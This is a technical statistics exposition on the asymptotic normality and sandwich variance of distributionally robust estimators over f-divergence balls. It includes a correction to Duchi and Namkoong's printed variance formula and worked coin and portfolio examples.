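At an interior minimum, all three derivatives average to zero. This means that the weighted gradients average to zero, the weights average to one, and the worst-case distribution lies on the boundary of the ambiguity set.

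The argument for ERM now carries over with $d+2$ parameters in place of $d$. Let $v^*$ be the minimiser of $g$ and $A$ the Hessian of $g$ there. The error $\hat v_n-v^*$ is roughly $-A^{-1}$ times the sample average of $\nabla H(v^*;X_i)$, and so

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat v_n-v^*)\;\to\;N\big(0,\;A^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(\nabla H(v^*;X))\,A^{-1}\big).$$

The first $d$ coordinates give the normal limit of $\hat\theta_n$, whose variance is the corresponding block of this matrix. That block in general differs from the shorter expression in Theorem 11.

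### What each assumption prevents

**Growth of $f$.** $f(t)$ must grow at least as fast as $t^k$ for some $k>1$. Then $f^*(s)$ grows no faster than $s^{k_*}$, where $k_*=k/(k-1)$, and the weights grow no faster than the loss raised to the power $1/(k-1)$. Without such a condition, a few extreme observations could receive weights that grow exponentially with their losses.

Near $\theta^*$ the loss must be differentiable in $\theta$ and satisfy $|\ell(\theta_0;x)-\ell(\theta_1;x)|\le K(x)\|\theta_0-\theta_1\|$. This excludes the 0-1 loss, which is discontinuous. Both $K(X)$ and $\ell(\theta^*;X)$ need finite moments of order $2k_*$, twice the order needed for consistency, because the central limit theorem requires the derivatives of $H$ to have finite variance. The derivative in $\lambda$ imposes the strongest moment condition because it contains $f(L)$, which grows like the loss raised to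 the power $k_*$.

For a chi-square ball and squared loss, the condition amounts to a finite eighth moment of the data. A condition on the derivative in $\theta$ alone would require only a finite sixth moment. Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom has a finite fourth moment, so its robust target exists and the estimator converges to it, but Theorem 11 does not apply.

The parameter that minimizes the worst-case risk must be unique. If two parameters tied, the estimate could jump between them from sample to sample, and no single normal distribution would describe its error. The dual variables must also be unique. For Cressie–Read balls with $k>1$, Duchi and Namkoong's Lemma 2 shows this when the loss is not constant and has a finite moment of order $k_*$.

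The lemma does not account for one boundary case. Its proof relies on strict convexity in the threshold $\tau$, which fails when only one loss value lies above $\tau$. For example, if a loss equals 1 with probability exactly $1/(1+2\rho)$ and 0 otherwise, every $\tau$ between 0 and 1 attains the minimum under a chi-square ball.

The theorem requires the loss at $\theta^*$ to exceed $\eta^*$ with positive probability. This ensures that $\lambda^*$ is positive, because the term $\lambda f^*\big((\ell-\eta)/\lambda\big)$ tends to infinity as $\lambda$ falls to zero wherever the loss exceeds $\eta$. If $\lambda^*$ were zero, the worst-case risk would already equal the largest possible loss, and a larger radius could not raise it. The biased coin meets the requirement as long as its robust target is below one half. At one half, both outcomes have the same loss and $\lambda^*$ is zero.

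**Curvature.** The function $g$ must be twice continuously differentiable near $v^*$ with a positive definite Hessian. If $g$ grew only as the fourth power of the distance from $v^*$, sampling noise could move the minimiser much further, and the error would typically shrink at the rate $n^{-1/6}$.

The coin allows a direct check. When every chi-square weight is positive, $H$ simplifies to $\ell+(\ell-\eta)^2/(2\lambda)+\lambda\rho$, so the best $\eta$ is the mean loss and the best $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the loss divided by $c$. With $p=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, the optimum is at $\theta=0.4$, $\lambda=0.08$, $\eta=0.10$, and the Hessian in that order of variables is

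$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&2.5&-2.5\\2.5&3.125&0\\-2.5&0&12.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading principal minors of $A$ are 3.5, about 4.7 and about 39, all positive, so $A$ is positive definite. In the coin example, asymptotic normality also follows without the general theory, because the robust estimate is a smooth function of the sample proportion near $p=0.2$, and a smooth function of an asymptotically normal estimate is asymptotically normal.

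### A smooth average of functions with corners

For chi-square, the slope of $f^*$ is $(1+s)_+$, which has a corner at $s=-1$. The curvature of $H(v;x)$ in $v$ therefore jumps wherever the loss of $x$ equals the threshold $\tau=\eta-\lambda$, and the sample average has such a jump for every observation. These jumps may make the curvature condition look impossible to meet.

Taking the expectation smooths out these corners unless one of them has positive probability. The relevant part of the chi-square dual is $\mathbb{E}(Z-\tau)_+^2$, where $Z$ is the loss. Its first derivative in $\tau$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}(Z-\tau)_+$, and its second is $2\Pr(Z>\tau)$. The second derivative is continuous at $\tau$ unless the loss equals $\tau$ with positive probability $m$, in which case the second derivative drops by $2m$ there.

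Duchi and Namkoong's sufficient condition for smoothness is that the loss is twice continuously differentiable in $\theta$, $\lambda^*$ is positive, and the loss equals the threshold with probability zero for all parameters and thresholds near the optimum. They compare this condition to the classical conditions for estimating a quantile. Discrete data can satisfy it because only thresholds near the optimum matter. The coin's losses of 0.18 and 0.08 each have positive probability, but the threshold is at 0.02, well away from both.

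How much the threshold matters depends on $k$. For $k$ below 2, $f^*$ is twice continuously differentiable, so mass at the threshold doesn't break smoothness. For $k$ above 2, the second derivative contains $\mathbb{E}(Z-\tau)_+^{k_*-2}$, whose exponent is negative. This expectation can be infinite even with no mass at the threshold, if the loss concentrates heavily just above it. A bounded density near the threshold is enough to make it finite.

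### How the proof works

Because of the corners, the sample average of $H$ can't be expanded to second order as in a textbook proof. Duchi and Namkoong instead apply a general theorem about minimisers of averages, whose proof expands only the expectation $g$ and separately controls how far the sample average is from $g$. The theorem assumes that $\hat v_n$ converges to $v^*$.

The control starts from an envelope, a single function of $x$ that bounds the slope of $H(\cdot;x)$ everywhere near $v^*$. Write $s=(\ell(\theta;x)-\eta)/\lambda$. By the growth condition, the derivative in $\theta$ is at most a constant times $|s|^{1/(k-1)}K(x)$ when $s$ is large. Young's inequality, $ab\le a^k/k+b^{k_*}/k_*$, separates the two factors, and the other derivatives obey similar bounds. The result is

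$$|H(v;x)-H(v^*;x)|\le M(x)\,\|v-v^*\|,\qquad M(x)\le C\Big[\frac{|\ell(\theta^*;x)|^{k_*}+|\eta^*|^{k_*}}{(\lambda^*)^{k_*}}+K(x)^{k_*}\Big]$$

for some constant $C$. The moments of order $2k_*$ make $M(X)$ square-integrable, and the division by $\lambda^*$ is harmless because $\lambda^*$ is positive.

The bound has to hold for all $v$ near $v^*$ at once, so the proof uses bracketing numbers. A bracket is the set of all functions between two functions $l\le u$, and the bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets of a given width that cover a class. The class here consists of the differences $H(v;\cdot)-H(v^*;\cdot)$ for $v$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$. Since $d+2$ numbers determine each difference, the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most $(d+2)\log(1+2/\delta)$ at relative width $\delta$. This grows slowly enough as $\delta$ shrinks that the largest gap between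 sample average and expectation over the class is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$.

The root-n rate follows from comparing the growth of $g$ near $v^*$ with the sampling fluctuation. If $\hat v_n$ is at distance $r$ from $v^*$, then $g(\hat v_n)$ exceeds $g(v^*)$ by at least a constant times $r^2$, because the Hessian is positive definite. This excess can be no larger than the sampling fluctuation, which is of order $r/\sqrt n$. Hence $r^2$ is at most of order $r/\sqrt n$, and $r$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

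It remains to magnify the neighbourhood by $\sqrt n$. Set $v=v^*+u/\sqrt n$. As $n$ grows,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[H\big(v^*+u/\sqrt n;X_i\big)-H(v^*;X_i)\Big]\;\to\;W^\top u+\tfrac12u^\top Au,\qquad W\sim N\big(0,\operatorname{Cov}(\nabla H(v^*;X))\big).$$

The linear term comes from the random sample and the quadratic term from the smooth expectation. The limit is a random quadratic function minimized at $u=-A^{-1}W$. Since $W$ is normal, this minimizer is also normal, with the sandwich covariance given above.

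The theorem also holds for an inexact solver, provided the worst-case risk of its solution exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/n$. An excess of $\delta$ in the objective can move the parameter by about $\sqrt{2\delta/h}$, where $h$ is the curvature. That shift is negligible compared with a standard error of order $1/\sqrt n$ only if $\delta$ is much smaller than $1/n$. With 10,000 observations, $1/n$ is $10^{-4}$, so a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ on the average loss is too loose.

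Theorem 11 gives the root-n rate for a fixed distribution, but for $k$ below 2, Duchi and Namkoong prove in the same paper that no estimator can reduce the excess worst-case risk faster than order $n^{-1/k_*}$ uniformly over distributions. For $k=3/2$, this is $n^{-1/3}$. Their lower bound uses distributions in which a rare outcome has a probability of order $1/n$, so the outcome becomes rarer as the sample grows. When the distribution is fixed, a large enough sample contains the rare outcome many times. The sample size at which the normal approximation becomes accurate therefore depends on the unknown distribution, and no single size suffices for all distributions.

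### Checking curvature without λ

For Cressie–Read balls, Duchi and Namkoong say that the curvature assumption can be relaxed, though they omit the proof as too involved. They require only that the objective in the threshold formula for $R_k$ has a positive definite Hessian at the optimum. This objective depends only on $\theta$ and $\tau$ because the minimisation over $\lambda$ is already done. Where both Hessians exist and $\lambda^*$ is positive, the relaxed condition is equivalent to the original, so the only gain is one variable fewer to check. The equivalence holds because the second derivative in $\lambda$ is always positive there, and a symmetric matrix with a positive diagonal entry is positive definite exactly when the matrix left after minimising out the corresponding variable is.

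They also give a criterion in terms of moments. Let $B=(\ell(\theta^*;X)-\tau^*)_+$ be the excess loss, and write $b_j=\mathbb{E}B^{k_*-j}$ for $j=0,1,2$ and $\gamma=\mathbb{E}[B^{k_*-2}\nabla\ell]$. For $k$ between 1 and 2 the relaxed condition holds if the matrix

$$(k-1)\,b_2\,\big(b_0b_2-b_1^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[B^{k_*-1}\nabla^2\ell\big]-b_1^2\,\gamma\gamma^\top$$

is positive definite, with the derivatives of the loss taken at $\theta^*$. At $k=2$ the loss must also have no mass at the threshold for parameters near the optimum.

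The condition is easy to check for the centre of a symmetric distribution. The gradient $\theta^*-X$ takes opposite values at mirror-image points while $B$ takes the same value, so the subtracted term is zero. The first term is positive unless all the positive excess losses are equal.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, as the coin example shows. With $p=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, the first term is $0.0016\times0.08=0.000128$ and the second is $0.0064\times0.04=0.000256$, so the difference is negative even though the Hessian computed earlier is positive definite. For chi-square, this happens because the criterion leaves out the variance of the gradient, which adds to the true curvature.

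The definition of $\theta^*$ does not involve $\lambda$ or $\eta$, and $\theta^*$ can be unique when they are not. The requirement that the dual variables be unique may therefore come more from the method of proof than from the problem itself. Duchi and Namkoong leave open whether one could avoid this requirement by directly analyzing the original problem, the maximum over distributions.

### Kullback–Leibler balls

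For the KL divergence, $f(t)$ grows more slowly than $t^k$ for every $k>1$, so it fails the growth condition of Theorem 11. But the proof uses that condition only to construct a square-integrable envelope, and for KL one can look for an envelope directly. The weights $L=e^{(\ell-\eta)/\lambda}$ are smooth, and their squares have finite expectation near the optimum if $\mathbb{E}\,e^{a\ell(\theta^*;X)}$ is finite for some $a>2/\lambda^*$. If a similar bound holds for nearby parameters and for the gradient, and the remaining assumptions hold, the same proof gives a normal limit.

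This requirement can restrict the radius. Consider the centre $\mu$ of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, again with squared loss. Reweighting by $e^{(x-\mu)^2/(2\lambda)}$ produces another normal distribution with the same centre and a variance $s$ times as large, where $s=\lambda/(\lambda-\sigma^2)$. Its divergence from the original is $\tfrac12(s-1-\log s)$, so the radius determines $s$. The squared weights have finite expectation only if $\lambda^*>2\sigma^2$, which is the same as $s<2$, and therefore only if

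$$\rho<\tfrac12(1-\log2)\approx0.153.$$

The estimator of the centre is asymptotically normal below this radius. Above it, the target still exists, but the weighted gradient has infinite variance, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. A chi-square ball has no such upper limit on the radius for normal data, because its weights grow only quadratically in $x$ and the normal distribution has finite moments of every order.

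If the penalty $\lambda$ on divergence is fixed in advance instead of the radius, only one dual variable remains. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) proves a limit theorem for a robust decision and one such auxiliary scalar. It writes the first-order conditions for both as one system of equations and shows that the pair is jointly asymptotically normal. Duchi and Namkoong take the same approach when they stack $\theta$ with two dual variables.

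### Limit theorems for the worst-case risk itself

Much of the earlier literature studies the optimal value (the lowest worst-case risk) rather than the parameter that attains it. The value is easier to handle because the gradient of $g$ is zero at $v^*$, so an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in $\hat v_n$ changes $g$ only by order $1/n$. The sample minimum therefore behaves like the sample average of $H$ at the fixed point $v^*$. Its limit is normal with variance $\operatorname{Var}H(v^*;X)$, and the argument does not require a positive definite Hessian.

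Krätschmer (2021), in *First order asymptotics of the sample average approximation method*, proves a theorem of this kind that covers KL. The worst case is defined by a penalty on the divergence instead of a ball, and the theorem requires of $f$ only that $f(t)/t$ tend to infinity. For KL, the penalised worst case is the entropic risk $\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{Z}$. The loss need not be continuous in the parameter, but a single function with finite exponential moments of every order must bound it for all parameters. Bounded losses meet this condition, but squared loss with normal data does not, because its exponential moments are finite only up to a certain order.

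Other theorems come from the study of coherent risk measures in finance. These are rules that assign a number to a random loss and satisfy four axioms, such as that a loss that is never smaller has at least as high a risk. Every coherent measure equals a worst-case expectation over some set of reweightings, and the worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball is one of them. The best-known is average value at risk, the mean of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of losses:

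$$\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\mathbb{E}(Z-t)_+\Big\}.$$

It is the limit of the Cressie–Read formula as $k\to\infty$, and the minimising $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss.

Guigues, Krätschmer and Shapiro (2016), in *Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs*, study risk measures defined as the worst case over mixtures of the mean and finitely many average values at risk. For a convex loss with suitable second moments, the optimal value has a normal limit if the optimal decision, mixture and quantiles are all unique. For average value at risk alone, they show that a unique quantile is also necessary. If a gap in the loss distribution leaves an interval of quantiles, the limit is the smaller of two normal variables, one for each end of the interval. In their simulations of optimal values, the normal approximation was already good with 20 observations,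 even for problems with up to 10,000 decision variables.

Higher powers of the excess loss need larger samples. Dentcheva, Penev and Ruszczyński (2015), in *Statistical Estimation of Composite Risk Functionals and Risk Optimization Problems*, study $\min_z\{z+c\,\|(Z-z)_+\|_p\}$, which is the Cressie–Read dual with $p=k_*$. They prove a normal limit for the estimated risk when the loss is bounded, and simulate unbounded losses with $p=2$ and $c=20$. Under the definitions used here, these values give a chi-square ball of radius 199.5, far larger than any in the coin example.

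For normal losses, the approximation was good and improved with the sample size, even though the threshold was 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so only about 19 of 4,000 observations would exceed it. For losses from t distributions with eight and six degrees of freedom, it was still relatively poor at 4,000 observations. With four degrees of freedom it failed, as expected from the theory, because the fourth moment of the loss is then infinite. The approximation also became less accurate as $p$ increased, which corresponds to a lower $k$.

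Work from 2026 applies similar tools to Wasserstein balls. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) proves a normal limit for an estimated probability $\hat p_N(\hat u_N)$, where the same $N$ draws also determine the scalar $\hat u_N$. Its proof first shows that replacing $u_*$ by $\hat u_N$ does not change the sampling fluctuation to leading order, and then expands the smooth function $p(u)$ around $u_*$:

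$$\sqrt N\big(\hat p_N(\hat u_N)-p(u_*)\big)=\sqrt N\big(\hat p_N-p\big)(u_*)-\frac{\sqrt N}{u_*^2}\big(\hat h_N-h\big)(u_*)+o_P(1).$$

Here $h$ is the function that determines $u_*$, $\hat h_N$ is its sample version, and $o_P(1)$ is a remainder that vanishes as $N$ grows. The second term comes from estimating the scalar. It is as large as the first, so a standard error that treats $\hat u_N$ as known is generally wrong.

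## What is the limiting variance, and how is it estimated?

To get a confidence interval for $\theta^*$ from a normal limit, the analyst must be able to compute the limit's variance. This variance includes sampling error in the dual variables $\lambda$ and $\eta$, because they are estimated from the same data as $\theta$. Duchi and Namkoong's proof accounts for this error, but the formula they state with their theorem leaves it out, so intervals based on that formula can be too wide or too narrow.

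### Gradient and Hessian of the dual objective

Write $s=(\ell(\theta;x)-\eta)/\lambda$, and collect the three derivatives of the dual objective from the previous section under one letter:

$$\psi_\theta=L\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x),\qquad \psi_\lambda=\rho-f(L),\qquad \psi_\eta=1-L.$$

Statisticians call such per-observation gradients scores.

The Hessian needs one more quantity, $\kappa=f^{*\prime\prime}(s)$, which measures how fast the weight grows with the loss. With $u=(\nabla\ell,\,-s,\,-1)$,

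$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb{E}[L\,\nabla^2\ell]&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\,uu^\top\big].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[L\,\nabla^2\ell]$ is the curvature of the loss itself, averaged under the worst-case distribution. The other term exists because the weights react. When $\theta$ moves, some losses rise, and the worst-case distribution shifts towards them. Written out, the blocks are

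$$A_{\theta\theta}=\mathbb{E}[L\nabla^2\ell]+\tfrac1\lambda\mathbb{E}[\kappa\nabla\ell\nabla\ell^\top],\qquad A_{\theta\lambda}=-\tfrac1\lambda\mathbb{E}[\kappa s\nabla\ell],\qquad A_{\theta\eta}=-\tfrac1\lambda\mathbb{E}[\kappa\nabla\ell],$$

$$A_{\lambda\lambda}=\tfrac1\lambda\mathbb{E}[\kappa s^2],\qquad A_{\lambda\eta}=\tfrac1\lambda\mathbb{E}[\kappa s],\qquad A_{\eta\eta}=\tfrac1\lambda\mathbb{E}[\kappa].$$

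For a Cressie–Read ball, $\kappa=L^{2-k}$ where the weight $L$ is positive, and $\kappa=0$ elsewhere. So for chi-square ($k=2$), $\kappa$ is 1 on every observation with positive weight, and for KL ($k=1$), it equals the weight.

### The full sandwich

Let $B=\mathbb{E}[\psi\psi^\top]$ be the covariance matrix of the $d+2$ scores. The limiting variance of $\hat\theta_n$ is the top-left $d\times d$ block of the joint covariance $A^{-1}BA^{-1}$.

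To see what the block contains, let the subscript $n$ stand for the pair $(\lambda,\eta)$ and split $A$ into $A_{\theta\theta}$, $A_{\theta n}$, $A_{n\theta}$ and $A_{nn}$. By the standard formula for inverting a partitioned matrix, the first $d$ rows of $A^{-1}$ are

$$V\,\big(I,\;-A_{\theta n}A_{nn}^{-1}\big),\qquad V=\big(A_{\theta\theta}-A_{\theta n}A_{nn}^{-1}A_{n\theta}\big)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying these rows into the scores gives

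$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta^*)\;\to\;N\big(0,\;V\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde\psi)\,V\big),\qquad \tilde\psi=\psi_\theta-A_{\theta n}A_{nn}^{-1}\psi_n.$$

Minimising the dual over $\lambda$ and $\eta$ at each $\theta$ gives the worst-case risk $R(\theta;P_0)$, whose Hessian at $\theta^*$ is $V^{-1}$. The formula therefore looks like the sandwich for ERM, with the worst-case risk in place of the average risk and $\tilde\psi$ in place of the loss gradient. The correction $A_{\theta n}A_{nn}^{-1}\psi_n$ accounts for the noise from estimating the dual variables.

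### The printed formula drops a term

Display (19) in the preprint by Duchi and Namkoong defines $V$ in the same way but gives the variance as

$$V\operatorname{Cov}\big(L\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*;X)\big)V,$$

which is the formula above without the correction. The journal version, which Duchi and Namkoong published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021, has the same display. Their proof, on the other hand, derives the limit of all $d+2$ estimates jointly, with the covariance of the complete gradient. The theorem's display then takes the $\theta$ block of each factor in $A^{-1}BA^{-1}$ and multiplies the blocks, which is not the same as multiplying the matrices and taking the block of the result. The two agree when $A_{\theta n}=0$ and in general not otherwise.

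The slip affects the confidence region that they build by plugging estimates into the displayed formula, but not the root-n rate or the normality. The 2024 review by Blanchet and colleagues restates the theorem with "some variance matrix", so the discrepancy isn't visible there. For a problem with a fixed penalty on divergence, *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* keeps the whole matrix, in the form $A^{-1}B(A^{-1})^\top$. The transpose is needed because the paper multiplies one first-order condition by a constant, which leaves the solution unchanged but makes $A$ asymmetric.

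### The coin, computed three ways

For the coin with $p=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, the robust estimate is the smooth function $\hat p+c\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ of the observed proportion. By the delta method, its limiting variance is the squared slope of that function times the variance for $\hat p$. The slope is

$$1+\frac{c\,(1-2p)}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=1+\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.8}=1.375,$$

and the limiting variance is $1.375^2\times0.16=0.3025$. This calculation does not use duality at all, so it can check the two formulas.

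For the sandwich we need the scores at $\theta=0.4$, $\lambda=0.08$, $\eta=0.10$. The loss gradient $\theta-X$ is $-0.6$ on heads and $0.4$ on tails.

| Outcome | Probability | $L$ | $\psi_\theta$ | $\psi_\lambda$ | $\psi_\eta$ | $\tilde\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.2 | 2 | −1.2 | −0.375 | −1 | −1.1 |
| Tails | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.09375 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

The Hessian from the previous section has $A_{\theta\lambda}=2.5$, $A_{\theta\eta}=-2.5$, $A_{\lambda\lambda}=3.125$, $A_{\eta\eta}=12.5$ and $A_{\lambda\eta}=0$. Hence $A_{\theta n}A_{nn}^{-1}=(0.8,\,-0.2)$, and $\tilde\psi=\psi_\theta-0.8\,\psi_\lambda+0.2\,\psi_\eta$ takes the values in the last column. Also

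$$V^{-1}=3.5-\frac{2.5^2}{3.125}-\frac{2.5^2}{12.5}=1,$$

which agrees with the worst-case risk near the target, $\tfrac12(\theta-q_+)^2$ plus a constant. The full sandwich is then $0.2\times1.1^2+0.8\times0.275^2=0.3025$, the delta-method answer. The printed formula gives $0.2\times1.2^2+0.8\times0.3^2=0.36$.

With 400 tosses, the correct standard error is 0.0275, but the printed formula gives 0.030. Its interval is therefore 9% too wide and covers the target in about 96.7% of large samples instead of 95%. The gap grows as heads become rarer. At $p=0.01$ with the same $c$, the printed formula overstates the standard error by 64%.

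The printed formula can also understate the variance. Take a fair coin, $p=0.5$, still with $c=0.5$, and suppose that the loss is $(1-\theta)^2/2$ on heads and $6\theta^2$ on tails, so an error on tails is penalized twelve times as heavily as the same error on heads. The heavier penalty pulls the prediction down to $\theta^*=0.2$. At this prediction, the loss is 0.32 on heads and 0.24 on tails, so the worst-case coin lands heads with probability $q=0.75$. The best prediction for heads probability $q$ is $q/(12-11q)$, and the delta method gives a variance of 0.182, while the printed formula gives 0.102. An interval based on the printed formula is a quarter too narrow, and its coverage tends to about 86%.

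### When the printed formula is right

For chi-square the correction has a form that is easy to interpret, as long as no weight reaches zero. In that case $\kappa=1$ and $L=1+s$, and the two constraints on the weights give $\mathbb{E}s=0$ and $\mathbb{E}s^2=2\rho$. Write $m=\mathbb{E}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*;X)$ for the ordinary, unweighted average gradient at the robust target. Since $\mathbb{E}[L\nabla\ell]=0$, we have $\mathbb{E}[s\nabla\ell]=-m$. The blocks become $A_{\theta\lambda}=m/\lambda$, $A_{\theta\eta}=-m/\lambda$, $A_{\lambda\lambda}=2\rho/\lambda$, $A_{\eta\eta}=1/\lambda$ and $A_{\lambda\eta}=0$, and so

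$$\tilde\psi=L\,\nabla\ell+m\Big[(1-L)-\frac{\rho-f(L)}{2\rho}\Big].$$

The correction is proportional to $m$. If the loss is convex, $m=0$ exactly when $\theta^*$ also minimises the average risk, so without truncation the printed formula is correct when the robust and average-risk targets coincide. When they differ, the correction generally changes the variance. In the first coin example, $m=0.2$.

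If some weights are zero, the condition becomes $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\,;\,L>0]=0$, where the average gradient is taken over the observations with positive weight. This can fail even when the targets are equal. For the centre of a symmetric distribution under squared loss, however, the mirror-image argument of the previous section gives $A_{\theta n}=0$ for every f-divergence, truncated or not. For standard normal data with $c=0.5$, both formulas give a limiting variance of about 1.26. Regression slopes also satisfy the condition when the linear model holds with errors independent of the covariates, even if the errors are skewed, because the slope gradient is then the residual times an independent covariate that we can centre at zero.

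For KL balls, $\kappa=L$, so $A_{\theta\eta}=-\mathbb{E}[L\nabla\ell]/\lambda=0$. The printed formula is therefore exact if the analyst fixes the penalty $\lambda$ instead of the radius. With a fixed radius, the noise in $\hat\lambda_n$ still affects the limiting variance.

### Partialling out the dual variables

The step from $\psi_\theta$ to $\tilde\psi$ is an instance of a general technique for handling nuisance parameters, which are quantities that an estimate depends on but that are not themselves of interest. Here they are $\lambda$ and $\eta$. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, start from linear regression. To get the coefficient on one variable, one can remove the parts of that variable and of the outcome that the control variables explain, then regress the residual outcome on the residual variable. This gives exactly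 the coefficient from the full regression. They call this partialling out.

A score is Neyman orthogonal if its expectation does not change, to first order, when the nuisance parameters move slightly away from their true values. The derivative of $\mathbb{E}\,\psi_\theta$ with respect to the dual variables is $A_{\theta n}$, which is generally not zero. For $\tilde\psi$ it is

$$A_{\theta n}-A_{\theta n}A_{nn}^{-1}A_{nn}=0.$$

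In the coin example, an error of 0.01 in $\eta$ moves the average of $\psi_\theta$ by $-0.025$ and leaves the average of $\tilde\psi$ unchanged to first order. The variance formula with $\tilde\psi$ therefore needs no further correction for estimating the dual variables. Ahrens and colleagues combine orthogonal scores with sample splitting because their nuisance parameters are functions fitted by machine learning, which can overfit. The robust estimator needs no splitting because its dual variables are just two scalars, which cannot overfit in that way.

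The radius is also a nuisance parameter if it is chosen from the data, for instance by cross-validation. In the coin example $\theta^*$ depends on $\rho$, so a data-driven radius adds noise that the sandwich omits. The exception is a setting where the choice doesn't change the target. Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures*, study portfolios that minimise weighted mixtures of average value at risk. Under a family of return distributions that includes the normal and the multivariate t, every such mixture has the same optimal portfolio for a given target return. They learn which mixture gives the smallest sampling variance from the same data they use to estimate the portfolio, and prove that the estimated portfolio has the same limiting distribution as if they had known the best mixture in advance.

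### From data to an interval

For a Cressie–Read ball with $k\le2$, or a KL ball, every ingredient of the sandwich is an average over the sample:

1. Minimise the dual over $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$. Some software minimises the threshold form instead and returns only $\hat\tau$, from which the formulas behind that form recover $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\eta$.
2. Compute $s_i=(\ell_i-\hat\eta)/\hat\lambda$ and the weights $L_i=f^{*\prime}(s_i)$. The weights should average one, the $f(L_i)$ should average $\rho$, and the weighted gradients should average zero. A failed check means that the solver stopped early or that the constraint on divergence does not bind.
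3. Stack the three scores of each observation into a vector $\hat\psi_i$ of length $d+2$, and let $\hat B$ be the average of $\hat\psi_i\hat\psi_i^\top$.
4. Compute $\hat A$ by replacing each expectation in the Hessian blocks with a sample average.
5. Form $\hat C=\hat A^{-1}\hat B\hat A^{-1}$. The standard error of $\hat\theta_j$ is $\sqrt{\hat C_{jj}/n}$, and the 95% interval is $\hat\theta_j\pm1.96$ standard errors.

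For a linear combination $a^\top\theta$, such as a prediction, the standard error is $\sqrt{a^\top\hat C_{\theta\theta}\,a/n}$. For the whole vector, a confidence region is the set of $\theta$ for which $n(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\hat C_{\theta\theta}^{-1}(\hat\theta-\theta)$ is below the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose an analyst sees 80 heads in 400 tosses and uses $c=0.5$. The estimate is 0.4, the plug-in variance is 0.3025, and the 95% interval runs from 0.346 to 0.454. The interval contains the robust target for a coin with $p=0.2$ and, as it should, excludes 0.2 itself.

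Duchi and Namkoong call the consistency of the plug-in estimates straightforward under their assumptions, and for chi-square it is, but the convergence can be slow. With squared loss, the normal limit needs a finite eighth moment of the data, and the estimate of the variance of $\psi_\lambda$ has a root-n error only if the sixteenth moment is finite. With heavy-tailed data, the standard error can therefore be unreliable even when the estimate is asymptotically normal.

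An analyst may skip part of the calculation by passing the worst-case weights to a weighted-regression routine as if they were known constants, or by holding $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\eta$ fixed and applying the ERM formula to $\theta$ alone. The table gives the limiting variance from each method in the three examples, all with $c=0.5$.

| Method | Coin, $p=0.2$ | Fair coin, costly tails | Centre of a standard normal |
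|---|---|---|---|
| Full sandwich | 0.3025 | 0.182 | 1.26 |
| Printed formula | 0.36 | 0.102 | 1.26 |
| Weights treated as known | 0.36 | 0.102 | 3.66 |
| $\lambda$ and $\eta$ treated as known | 0.029 | 0.0008 | 1.26 |

Treating the weights as known nearly triples the variance for the normal centre, because it ignores that when $\theta$ moves up, the observations far below it gain weight and pull it back. Treating the dual variables as known is harmless in the symmetric case, where $A_{\theta n}=0$, but badly wrong for the coins. For the coin with $p=0.2$ and 400 tosses, it gives a standard error of 0.0086 instead of 0.0275.

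### When the Hessian needs a density

This recipe fails for average value at risk, the worst case over all distributions whose weights do not exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. It is also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Here the conjugate $f^*$ is piecewise linear, so $\kappa$ is zero everywhere except at a corner, where it is infinite. If the loss is also linear in $\theta$, as for a portfolio, every observation has zero curvature and the plug-in Hessian is zero.

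The population risk is nevertheless curved. Zhou and Yuan compute its Hessian for a portfolio with weights $w$ and returns $r$, whose loss is $-w^\top r$:

$$\nabla^2_w\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{p(\tau)}{1-\alpha}\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(r\mid -w^\top r=\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss and $p(\tau)$ is the density of the loss there. A small change in $w$ alters which days belong to the worst $1-\alpha$ share, and the number of days that enter or leave depends on how many have losses near $\tau$. A general loss adds the term $\mathbb{E}[L\nabla^2\ell]$.

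The only dual variable left is $\tau$, and its correction turns out not to need the density. The factor $p(\tau)$ appears in both $A_{\theta n}$ and $A_{nn}$ and cancels, which leaves

$$\tilde\psi=L\,\nabla\ell+(1-L)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\mid\ell=\tau].$$

$V$ still depends on the density $p(\tau)$, and with a linear loss the standard error is inversely proportional to that density. An analyst who overestimates $p(\tau)$ by 20% gets a 95% interval that is 17% too narrow and covers about 90% of the time. Errors of this size are easy to make because data near a high quantile are sparse. To estimate the density, the analyst must choose a bandwidth, which sets how close to $\tau$ a loss must be to count. The conditional moments require a similar choice.

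A parametric model avoids the need to choose a bandwidth. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) derives the sandwich variance for normally distributed returns, where the density at the quantile has a closed form. In simulations with five assets and 250 to 2,000 observations, the predicted spread of the portfolio's true mean and true risk came closer to the simulated spread as the sample grew. The prediction was better for the mean than for the risk.

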